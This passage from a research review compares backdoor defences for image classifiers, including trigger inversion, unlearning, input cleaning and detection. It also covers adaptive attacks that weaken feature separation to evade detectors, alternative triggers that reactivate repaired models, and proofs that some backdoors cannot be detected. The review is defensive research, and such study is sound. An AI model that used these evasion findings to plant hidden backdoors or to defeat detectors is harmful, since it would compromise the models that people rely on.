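Unlearning with BTI-DBF left the attack success rate below 10% in all 16 of its designers' tests, on CIFAR-10, traffic signs and an ImageNet subset. The BAN team's result of 100% on the blended trigger contradicts this. Their result is consistent with the full-mask failure they found in BTI-DBF, and the two teams used different blended triggers.

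### How much of the credit belongs to inversion?

Ordinary fine-tuning on clean images, with no inverted trigger, removed three of the five backdoors in the BAN tests. It left attack success rates of 1.10% for WaNet, 0.46% for input-aware triggers and 4.46% for BppAttack. Unlearning with BTI-DBF did slightly worse on WaNet and input-aware triggers, and it left lower benign accuracy, averaging 90.71% over the five attacks compared with 93.40% after fine-tuning.

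The pattern repeats on larger datasets. With 200 classes, fine-tuning left the attack success rates of all three triggers below 2%. On Tiny ImageNet, a WaNet model's benign accuracy fell from 58.32% to 51.53% with fine-tuning and to 39.49% with unlearning.

It is unclear why fine-tuning on clean images would be enough to remove some of these backdoors. The BAN paper argues that it cannot remove a backdoor because clean data does not activate the backdoor. That explanation fits the patch and blended results but not the other three. WaNet and input-aware attackers train the model to ignore triggers that are almost correct, which may leave it with a narrow rule that small changes to the weights disrupt.

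In these tests, inversion helped against the patch trigger, where unlearning left an attack success rate of 13.12%, compared with 87.81% for fine-tuning. It also helped against an all-to-all version of WaNet, where unlearning left 1.72% and fine-tuning left 18.03%, but it did not help against the blended trigger. BAN's own repair method needs no inverted trigger. It fine-tunes the model while adding harmful noise to its weights, and it left a success rate of at most 4.10% on any of the five attacks.

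The control's result does not hold consistently in other papers. The BTI-DBF team tested NAD, a form of fine-tuning guided by a second, cleaner model. NAD left BppAttack at 98.90% on CIFAR-10, compared with 5.02% after unlearning, and a blended trigger at 72.47% on ImageNet, compared with 8% or less. Fine-tuning also depends on having enough data. The BAN team used 5% of the training set, or 2,500 images for CIFAR-10. With only 100 images, NAD left WaNet at 27.52% in Wang and colleagues' tests and lowered benign accuracy by eight points, while flipping left WaNet at 0.04% and barely lowered benign accuracy. So the case for inversion is stronger when clean images are scarce, at least for the triggers on which flipping works.

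Unlearning always includes some fine-tuning, which alone may have caused any drop in attack success. A paper that reports a large drop on WaNet or input-aware triggers without a fine-tuning control therefore shows little about its inversion.

### Does the inverted trigger have to be accurate?

Many researchers have assumed that a recovered trigger can remove a backdoor without closely matching the planted one. MESA's results support this view, since unlearning with its varied patches worked nearly as well as unlearning with the planted one. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe the same view in *Isolate Trigger* before arguing against it. They cite a result in which unlearning with random images as triggers brought the attack success rate below 30%, provided the defender knew the target class. Random images contain nothing of the planted trigger, so this is perhaps better evidence that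 retraining works than that rough triggers help.

Their objection concerns triggers that overlap with what the picture shows, such as a coloured square over a face or a smile. Searching carelessly for such a trigger tends to return the target person's face, and unlearning that face leaves the trigger working. Their method, IsTr, pushes images away from their own class instead of towards a target. It also compares the suspect model with one trained on the defender's clean data, to filter out ordinary class features.

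To show that accuracy pays, Sun and colleagues compare six backdoors:

| Backdoor | Average pixel difference from the planted trigger | Planted trigger's success after repair |
|---|---|---|
| Digits, two triggers | 0.0026 | 0.04% |
| Digits, patch | 0.0052 | 0.10% |
| Traffic signs, patch | 0.0224 | 0.13% |
| Faces, coloured square | 0.0708 | 0.22% |
| Digits, stripes | 0.2290 | 2.17% |
| Traffic signs, stripes | 0.2897 | 2.60% |

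The two columns rise together without exception. But every row uses IsTr, so the comparison is between attacks, not between accurate and inaccurate triggers for the same attack. The triggers in the two worst rows are both stripes over the whole image, which may be harder to unlearn however accurately they are recovered. Even the worst result is only 2.60%, low enough to satisfy a defender.

A fairer test holds the attack fixed and makes the inversion worse. BTI-DBF's ablation does roughly this by leaving out the step that separates benign features. Without that step, the attack success rate after unlearning was 28.39% instead of 0.94% for WaNet, 33.87% instead of 1.22% for input-aware triggers, and 84.44% instead of 5.02% for BppAttack. Better inversion clearly helped, but it did not have to match the planted trigger more closely. For the blended trigger, separation slightly increased the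 feature distance from the planted trigger, yet the success rate after repair fell from 18.58% to 7.92%.

Both sides are partly right. Unlearning needs images that activate the same backdoor, but it doesn't need a copy of the trigger. A rough inversion may or may not produce such images.

### Cleaning without inversion

Accuracy should matter more for cleaning, because a network trained to ignore the wrong change may still respond to the real trigger. *REFINE* shows this with the blended trigger that BTI-DBF inverted poorly on CIFAR-10. After cleaning, the trigger still worked on 61.52% of images. On a 50-class subset of ImageNet, the figures were 97.67% for the blended trigger and 92.17% for WaNet. The BTI-DBF paper had reported 1.41% and 0.14% on its own 100-class subset.

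REFINE avoids inversion altogether. Its starting point is a problem with defences that blur, shrink or repaint each picture. A light change leaves the trigger working, while a heavy one also destroys what the picture shows. Chen and colleagues support this with a bound:

average change in the model's output ≤ 2α √K · W

Here *K* is the number of classes, α depends on how the change alters the distribution of images, and *W* measures how far the features move. A defence has to allow large movements in feature space to change the model's answer on triggered images a lot, but having to preserve the answer on clean images tends to keep those movements small.

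REFINE gets round this by shuffling the labels:

1. Choose a fixed rule that translates every output class into a different one, for example "truck" into "dog".
2. Train a U-Net to alter pictures so that the translated answer is right. A dog picture must now make the unchanged model answer "truck".
3. Use the model's own answers on unlabelled clean pictures as the correct labels.
4. Add a loss that makes altered pictures of the same class resemble one another.

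No image may keep its original output class, so the U-Net has to rebuild every image, which should destroy the trigger. Across seven attacks on two datasets, REFINE reduced attack success to between 0% and 2.71%, with 1.73% for the blended trigger on CIFAR-10. Benign accuracy there fell by less than three percentage points. Without the shuffled labels, six of the seven triggers still worked on 63% to nearly 100% of images. The main tests include WaNet but not input-aware triggers or BppAttack.

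These attack success rates may overstate how well the method works. If a trigger survives the U-Net and the model predicts "ship", as the attacker intended, the rule changes "ship" to some other class, say "frog". The attack then no longer counts as a success, although the picture is still misclassified. The share of triggered pictures that get their correct label would show whether the method corrects predictions or only replaces one wrong label with another, but the main results give only attack success and benign accuracy.

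TRIM, a newer method from *Beyond Small Patches* (Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, 2026), needs only the model's outputs. It divides each image into regions, repaints them one at a time, and removes those whose repainting changes the label. On CIFAR-10, this reduced the success rate of input-aware triggers from 98.12% to 16.34%, TRIM's weakest result.

### Other triggers for the same backdoor

All the results so far use the planted trigger to measure repair. *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* (2024) warns that a low success rate on that trigger does not mean the backdoor features are gone. It describes an attack that reactivates the backdoor in a repaired model using only queries. *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* builds on this with a threat model in which the attacker computes a new perturbation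 for each image.

Abad and colleagues make the most direct case. They call any change that looks different from the planted trigger but activates the same backdoor an alternative trigger. They search for one along the backdoor direction *d*, the planted trigger's average feature shift scaled to length 1. For each image they solve

maximise over x′:  −L( f(x′), t ) + β ⟨ g(x′), d ⟩,  with every pixel of x′ within ε of x

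The first term favours the target class *t*, and the second rewards features that lie far along *d*. The search starts from the image plus a little random noise and takes 200 steps. Each step moves every pixel by up to two levels out of 255, and the search trims any change beyond ε.

With ε at 32 levels, the resulting triggers worked on 63% to 100% of images across four attacks, three datasets and two networks. On CIFAR-10 they outperformed the planted trigger in every case. They also changed the images far more than the planted warp did, scoring about 0.2 on SSIM, where identical images score 1, compared with 0.94 for the warp.

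Abad and colleagues say they prove that alternative triggers are an inevitable consequence of backdoor training. Their argument has three steps. First, they assume that the planted trigger moves most images' features by a large amount along *d*. Second, the last layer computes the target's score as a weighted sum, with weights *w*. A shift *s* in the features therefore adds

w · s = (w · d)(d · s) + r

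where *r* comes from the part of the shift at right angles to *d*. Their measurements show that w · d is large for the target class and small for the others, and they expect *r* to be small, so any change that moves the features along *d* favours the target. Adding the average shift to the clean dog's features had this effect in the four-neuron model. It doesn't matter which pixels produced the shift.

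The third step is to show that other pixel changes can produce it. Abad and colleagues argue that they can because a network compresses many images into similar features. This makes alternative triggers plausible but doesn't prove that they exist within a given pixel limit. Their assumption that a trigger survives small disturbances does guarantee that slightly disturbed copies of the planted trigger also work. The evidence for very different triggers comes from the experiments.

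They then repaired CIFAR-10 models with BAN and NAD and searched again. Guessing would give 10%.

| Planted trigger | Planted, after BAN | Alternative, after BAN | Planted, after NAD | Alternative, after NAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 11.73% | 80.88% | 8.92% | 63.38% |
| Blended | 9.44% | 87.48% | 7.86% | 79.11% |
| WaNet | 8.58% | 81.96% | 10.37% | 68.06% |
| Input-aware | 21.13% | 74.22% | 10.43% | 85.02% |

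The paper's introduction gives a figure of more than 90%. None of these figures is that high, but the gap between the columns is large throughout. Even perfect inversion would not close it. When Abad and colleagues unlearned the planted trigger itself, its success rate fell close to chance, except with input-aware triggers, but alternative triggers often stayed highly effective.

Unlearning the alternative triggers worked even less well. In the ResNet-18 models for CIFAR-10, the perturbations used for the repair still worked afterwards on 97.70% of images for the patch backdoor and 99.28% for WaNet. Only the input-aware model improved, to 17.76%, and a new search with ε at 32 levels raised the rate back to 73.75%.

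Ordinary adversarial examples also usually survive brief retraining. Clean models are vulnerable to them too, so an alternative trigger that works on 80% of images after repair might have nothing to do with the backdoor. The term that rewards movement along *d* is meant to rule this out. But *d* points towards the target class by construction, and Abad and colleagues found that a standard attack without that term reached similar success and alignment. They tested the planted triggers on clean models, where the triggers had no effect, but did not run their search on clean models.

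A defender would need that missing comparison. The search could succeed on 80% of images in a repaired model. If it also succeeds on 80% in a model that never had a backdoor, the repair has removed whatever advantage the backdoor gave. If it succeeds on only 30% in the clean model, much of the backdoor is still there. The planted trigger's success rate would be about 10% in both cases, so it can't distinguish them.

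## How well does inversion work against attackers who know the defence?

FeatureRE, UNICORN and BTI-DBF search for triggers in different ways, but all three need backdoor features to differ from benign ones. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their method, BTI-DBF, implicitly relies on this separation to some extent.

An attacker who controls training can try to weaken the separation. Researchers call an attack adaptive if its designer knows the defence it will face. Most of the evidence on adaptive attacks comes from the defenders, who usually tried only one or two against their own method.

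### Does a successful backdoor have to be separable?

Wang and colleagues argue that mixing backdoor features with benign ones lowers accuracy on clean or triggered images, so if a backdoor works well, its features must be separable by the time they reach the last convolutional layer, where FeatureRE searches. They add that later layers separate features more cleanly, so backdoor features that are separate at one layer should stay separate in all later ones.

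To test this, they trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with an extra loss that discourages the separation.

| | Ordinary patch backdoor | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Benign accuracy | 94.34% | 87.36% |
| Success rate of the planted trigger | 99.98% | 93.67% |
| FeatureRE's detection accuracy | 98% | 65% |

Guessing would give 50% accuracy on equal numbers of clean and backdoored models. If this test used 20 of each, like the main patch test, and FeatureRE again flagged one clean model, it found only 7 of the 20 backdoors. With 40 models, the true accuracy could be anywhere from about 50% to nearly 80%.

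This lowered benign accuracy by seven percentage points, but the trigger still worked on more than nine images out of ten. The drop might make a buyer suspicious if they know that ResNet-18 normally reaches about 94% on CIFAR-10, but probably not if they have a private dataset and no published results to compare with.

One attack can't establish a claim about all successful backdoors. It shows that one way of discouraging separation lowers accuracy, but another way might lower it less. The three figures also don't show whether the attack mixed the features, because adding a loss term can lower accuracy for other reasons.

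The argument also has a gap, which the four-neuron model from the section on FeatureRE illustrates. Suppose the trigger raises neuron 3, the ordinary ship neuron, to 8.9 and leaves neuron 4 at zero. A triggered dog then has the features (4, 1, 8.9, 0), and the model labels it "ship". The backdoor works perfectly, and clean dogs, cats and ships keep their correct labels, even though the backdoor has no features of its own.

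Real backdoors can come fairly close to this. The composite attack builds its trigger from benign features, and Zhang and colleagues measured almost the same angle for it as for a model without a backdoor. Yet a composite-attack model that Xu and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 had 92.79% benign accuracy and a 97.10% attack success rate. The two teams trained different models, and the angle is not exactly the property that FeatureRE needs, but together the results are evidence against the idea that a backdoor needs clear separation to succeed.

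### BTI-DBF's adaptive tests measure repair

Xu and colleagues tested BTI-DBF's two repair methods on two attacks. Other researchers designed the first, Adap-Blend, to make triggered images harder to separate from clean ones in feature space. Xu and colleagues designed the second, a patch attack that also trains the supposedly suspect features to classify clean images correctly. The last two columns give the planted trigger's success rate after each repair.

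| Attack | Benign accuracy before repair | Planted trigger before repair | After cleaning each input | After unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary patch | 92.82% | 99.88% | 1.23% | 1.36% |
| Adap-Blend | 94.68% | 81.46% | 4.84% | 1.85% |
| Adaptive patch | 92.52% | 99.98% | 5.32% | 0.78% |

The repairs clearly work on these models. It is less certain that the inversion works, because the paper gives neither the target identification rate nor the feature distance for the two attacks.

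A low attack success rate after cleaning is weak evidence that inversion worked well. When the team removed the separation step from BTI-DBF, cleaning still reduced an ordinary blended trigger to 6.87% and BppAttack to 3.71%. Adap-Blend could therefore have fallen to 4.84% even if it had completely defeated the separation step. The evidence is better for the adaptive patch, which fell to 0.78%. Unlearning without the separation step left an ordinary patch at 35.08%, which suggests that separation still contributed something against the adaptive one.

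The adaptive patch attack lowered benign accuracy by only 0.3 percentage points and did not lower attack success. If Wang and colleagues are right that mixing features substantially reduces performance, this attack probably mixed them very little. Xu and colleagues also suspect that obscuring the features is very hard, and they credit the repeated inversion during repair for the defence's success.

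The attack may have been too weak. It prepares the model for one particular feature mask, but the defender learns a new mask on the finished model and another in each round of repair. The attack's requirement may also be easy to meet. When the BAN team examined ordinary patch models with a size penalty on the mask, the suspect features already classified clean images with a loss of only 0.26.

Xu and colleagues also used a dataset of 1,710 people's faces to test a natural backdoor, whose trigger is something that already appears in the photographs. Cleaning reduced the attack's success rate from 99.96% to 2.70%, and unlearning reduced it to 2.86%. Benign accuracy fell from 82.53% to 75.54% with cleaning and to 73.92% with unlearning, a larger loss than in the team's main tests. They list this as an adaptive test, but nobody designed the attack to evade BTI-DBF.

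### Source-specific dynamic triggers

Xu and colleagues, the separate team behind BAN, compared six detectors on two attacks meant to bring backdoor and benign features closer together. In their text, they call the first attack Adap-Blend and describe a blended Hello Kitty trigger. In their results table, they call it Adap-Patch, the name of a related attack that uses patches, so it is unclear which attack the results describe. The second attack, SSDT, uses a single source class and a trigger that differs from image to image. The table gives the number of ResNet-18 models flagged out of 20, with the team's earlier counts for input-aware and clean models for comparison.

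| Models | Neural Cleanse | TABOR | FeatureRE | UNICORN | Repaired BTI-DBF | BAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adap-Blend or Adap-Patch | 18 | 15 | 17 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| SSDT | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Input-aware, all source classes | 0 | 0 | 15 | 11 | 20 | 20 |
| Clean | 0 | 0 | 2 | 6 | 0 | 0 |

The paper's own results don't support its claim that BAN resists both attacks while the other methods fail. All six detectors found most of the models backdoored by the first attack, and the repaired version of BTI-DBF did as well as BAN against both attacks.

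The BAN paper attributes the failures on SSDT to backdoor features that lie close to the benign ones, and BAN's success to noise in the weights. But repaired BTI-DBF adds no noise to the weights and still detected every SSDT model. SSDT's single source class may explain the failures better, because a search for one change that works on every class will miss a trigger that works on only one. This restriction may hurt BTI-DBF less, because it does not require its changes to move images into a chosen class. Testing the same dynamic trigger with all source classes would help separate the two explanations.

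UNICORN flagged none of the 20 SSDT models, although it flagged 6 of the 20 clean ones. If it flagged SSDT models at the same rate as clean ones, the chance of all 20 passing would be less than one in a thousand. The attack's training seems to make the model less sensitive to the universal changes that UNICORN otherwise finds, so a detector can rate a backdoored model as safer than a clean one.

Neither attack targets BAN's main signal, which is how noise in the weights affects predictions. BAN's perfect scores therefore show that it withstands two attacks on feature separation, but not how it would fare against an attacker who had studied BAN. The BAN paper also warns against overconfidence because there is no theoretical guarantee that the backdoor will always be removed.

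### Triggers hidden among the features of a face

Sun and colleagues designed IsTr for triggers that overlap with what the picture shows. It works in four steps:

1. For each clean image, train a generator to strengthen the image's own class, then apply the opposite of its output. This moves the image away from its class without choosing a destination.
2. Count which classes the altered images end up in. For each original class, a clustering algorithm divides the possible destinations into two groups and picks out the suspicious ones.
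3. Make small changes to an image and compare how strongly the suspect model and a model trained only on clean data respond.
4. Keep the places where the difference is of medium size, and repeat the search with changes allowed only there.

With *f* as the suspect model, *f*ₛ as the clean one and *x*ᵢ as a slightly changed version of image *x*, the score in step 3 is

‖ f(x) − f(xᵢ) ‖ − ‖ fₛ(x) − fₛ(xᵢ) ‖

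Sun and colleagues keep the medium scores because they expect a model to respond most strongly to the features it trained on longest. They therefore expect the strongest response to a face, a weaker one to a trigger and the weakest to meaningless noise. They assume the attacker adds the backdoor in a short round of fine-tuning after normal training. With ordinary data poisoning, the model trains on triggered images from the first epoch, so this order may not hold.

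The next table gives the share of backdoored classes that each method found.

| Trigger | GangSweep | Neural Cleanse | MESA | IsTr |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stripes on digits | 78% | 11% | 50% | 99% |
| Stripes on traffic signs | 81% | 10% | 19% | 83% |
| Coloured square on faces | 56% | 95% | 50% | 99% |
| Smile | 62% | 72% | 60% | 99% |

IsTr has the highest rate in every row, though its lead is small on traffic signs, and Neural Cleanse comes close on the coloured square. The paper also reports accuracies of up to 99%, but these mean little for faces, because with 83 people and one target, a program that called every class clean would be 98.8% accurate.

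Repair also worked, reducing the smile trigger's success rate to 1.78%. In a face model with four different triggers, IsTr found 89.4% of the backdoored classes, and after repair each trigger worked on less than 3% of images.

False alarms are the main uncertainty. When Sun and colleagues ran IsTr on clean models, it found triggers that worked on 81.42% of digits, 73.66% of traffic signs and 90.48% of faces. They treat these triggers as natural backdoors worth repairing. That is reasonable if the goal is a more robust model, but a user checking whether a supplier had tampered with the model would wrongly conclude that it had.

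A trigger's success rate isn't enough to show whether inversion worked either. On both face triggers, the changes Neural Cleanse found worked on 99% of images, as often as IsTr's, although they tended to look like faces.

Sun and colleagues argue that an attacker may be unable to evade IsTr, since every backdoor needs a trigger. Their tests don't establish this, because the attacks all come from earlier work and none targets the order of face, trigger and noise that IsTr assumes. The comparison also leaves out FeatureRE, UNICORN and BTI-DBF.

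### Traces in images, features and weights

An attacker who hides a backdoor in one place may expose it in another. Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues (2026), in *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints*, measured the traces that ten attacks leave in the triggered images, the model's features and its weights. Across four datasets, they found no family of attacks that left small traces in all three places.

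| Attacks | Traces in images | Traces in features | Traces in weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch and blended | Small to mixed | Large | Large |
| WaNet and BppAttack | Small | Mixed | Mixed to large |
| Adap-Patch and Adap-Blend | Mixed | Small | Mixed |
| Clean-label | Large | Small to mixed | Small |
| Attacker controls training or edits the model | Mixed | Large | Mixed to large |

The next table gives the detailed CIFAR-10 figures, which are more useful for judging the separability argument. It compares the two attacks that reduce separation with their ordinary counterparts, all with 0.3% of training images poisoned. Separation in training images is a silhouette score, which is 1 for two perfectly separate clusters and about 0 for overlapping ones. Separation in test images is the distance between the two feature distributions. Channel gain is an upper limit on how strongly any network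 channel can amplify its input.

| Model | Benign accuracy | Planted trigger's success | Separation, training images | Separation, test images | Channel gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 94.7% | – | – | – | 6.09 |
| Patch | 94.7% | 100% | 0.355 | 2.54 | 7.99 |
| Adap-Patch | 94.5% | 92.2% | 0.050 | 1.91 | 9.91 |
| Blended | 94.8% | 94.8% | 0.276 | 2.08 | 5.76 |
| Adap-Blend | 94.6% | 87.9% | 0.149 | 2.10 | 7.70 |

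Both attacks reduced attack success by about seven or eight points but had almost no effect on benign accuracy. FeatureRE's adaptive attack reduced benign accuracy by seven points, but evidently not every attempt to reduce separation causes that loss.

How much separation these attacks remove depends on which images are measured. Tajalli and colleagues point out that the attacks use a weaker trigger in the training images than at test time. Adap-Blend looks much less separable than the ordinary blended attack on the training images, but it is no less separable on test images with the full trigger (2.10 against 2.08). The test-image comparison matters more here because inversion searches for a trigger that works on new images. The good results against Adap-Blend may therefore be partly because the attack leaves the separation largely intact when the trigger is in use.

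Channel gain is higher for both attacks than for their ordinary counterparts, which suggests that hiding a backdoor from one kind of inspection can make it easier to find with another. But channel gain alone would be a poor detector, because the ordinary blended model has a lower gain than the clean one.

A small trace can also mean that the backdoor failed. BppAttack left almost no separation in a Tiny ImageNet model (0.049), but its trigger worked on only 4.72% of images. When more training images were poisoned, the success rate rose to 98.43% and the separation to 1.36. Adap-Patch is especially unreliable. Across four datasets and two poisoning rates, it reached a success rate of 60% in only two of the eight ResNet-18 models.

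Measuring separation requires triggered images, which the defender doesn't have. A backdoor that is easy to see when the planted trigger is known may still be hard for an inversion method to find.

### What do the undetectability proofs rule out?

Some backdoors may be impossible to find by any practical method. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that for certain simple networks with random weights in the first layer, no efficient test can tell a backdoored network from a clean one, even with full access to the weights and training data. The proof assumes that certain mathematical problems cannot be solved efficiently. A second result applies to any model, but only protects the backdoor from a defender who can run the model without seeing its weights. This result doesn't limit trigger inversion, which uses the weights.

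If its assumptions hold, the first result rules out an efficient detector that is guaranteed to work on every possible network. Neither result shows that backdoors are undetectable in ordinary classifiers trained on poisoned images. Defenders can still hope to find those backdoors, but they have to show by experiment how many they can find.

### What would a fair adaptive test need?

FeatureRE's test compares an ordinary attack with one adaptive attack, so it doesn't show how detection accuracy changes between the two. If detection accuracy stays near 98% until benign accuracy has fallen to 88%, the attacker must give up substantial benign accuracy to evade detection. If detection accuracy drops to 65% after benign accuracy falls by only one point, the attacker can often evade detection while giving up little. Varying the strength of the adaptive loss would show which is true.

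The tester should also check that the attack worked as intended, by measuring separation on new images with the full trigger and confirming that the trigger still works. Otherwise a defence can pass because the attack was weak. The attack should target the signal that the particular defence uses, which for BAN is the effect of noise in the weights. The attack's designer should be able to run the defence and revise the attack several times.

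Clean models should go through training as similar as possible to that of the backdoored models, because an adaptive loss changes a model whether or not it has a backdoor. The defender should fix the detection thresholds before anyone sees the results. If a method is claimed to recover the trigger, the evaluation should include target identification and feature distance under attack as well as detection accuracy. Any repair result should be compared with a control in which the model is only fine-tuned on clean images.
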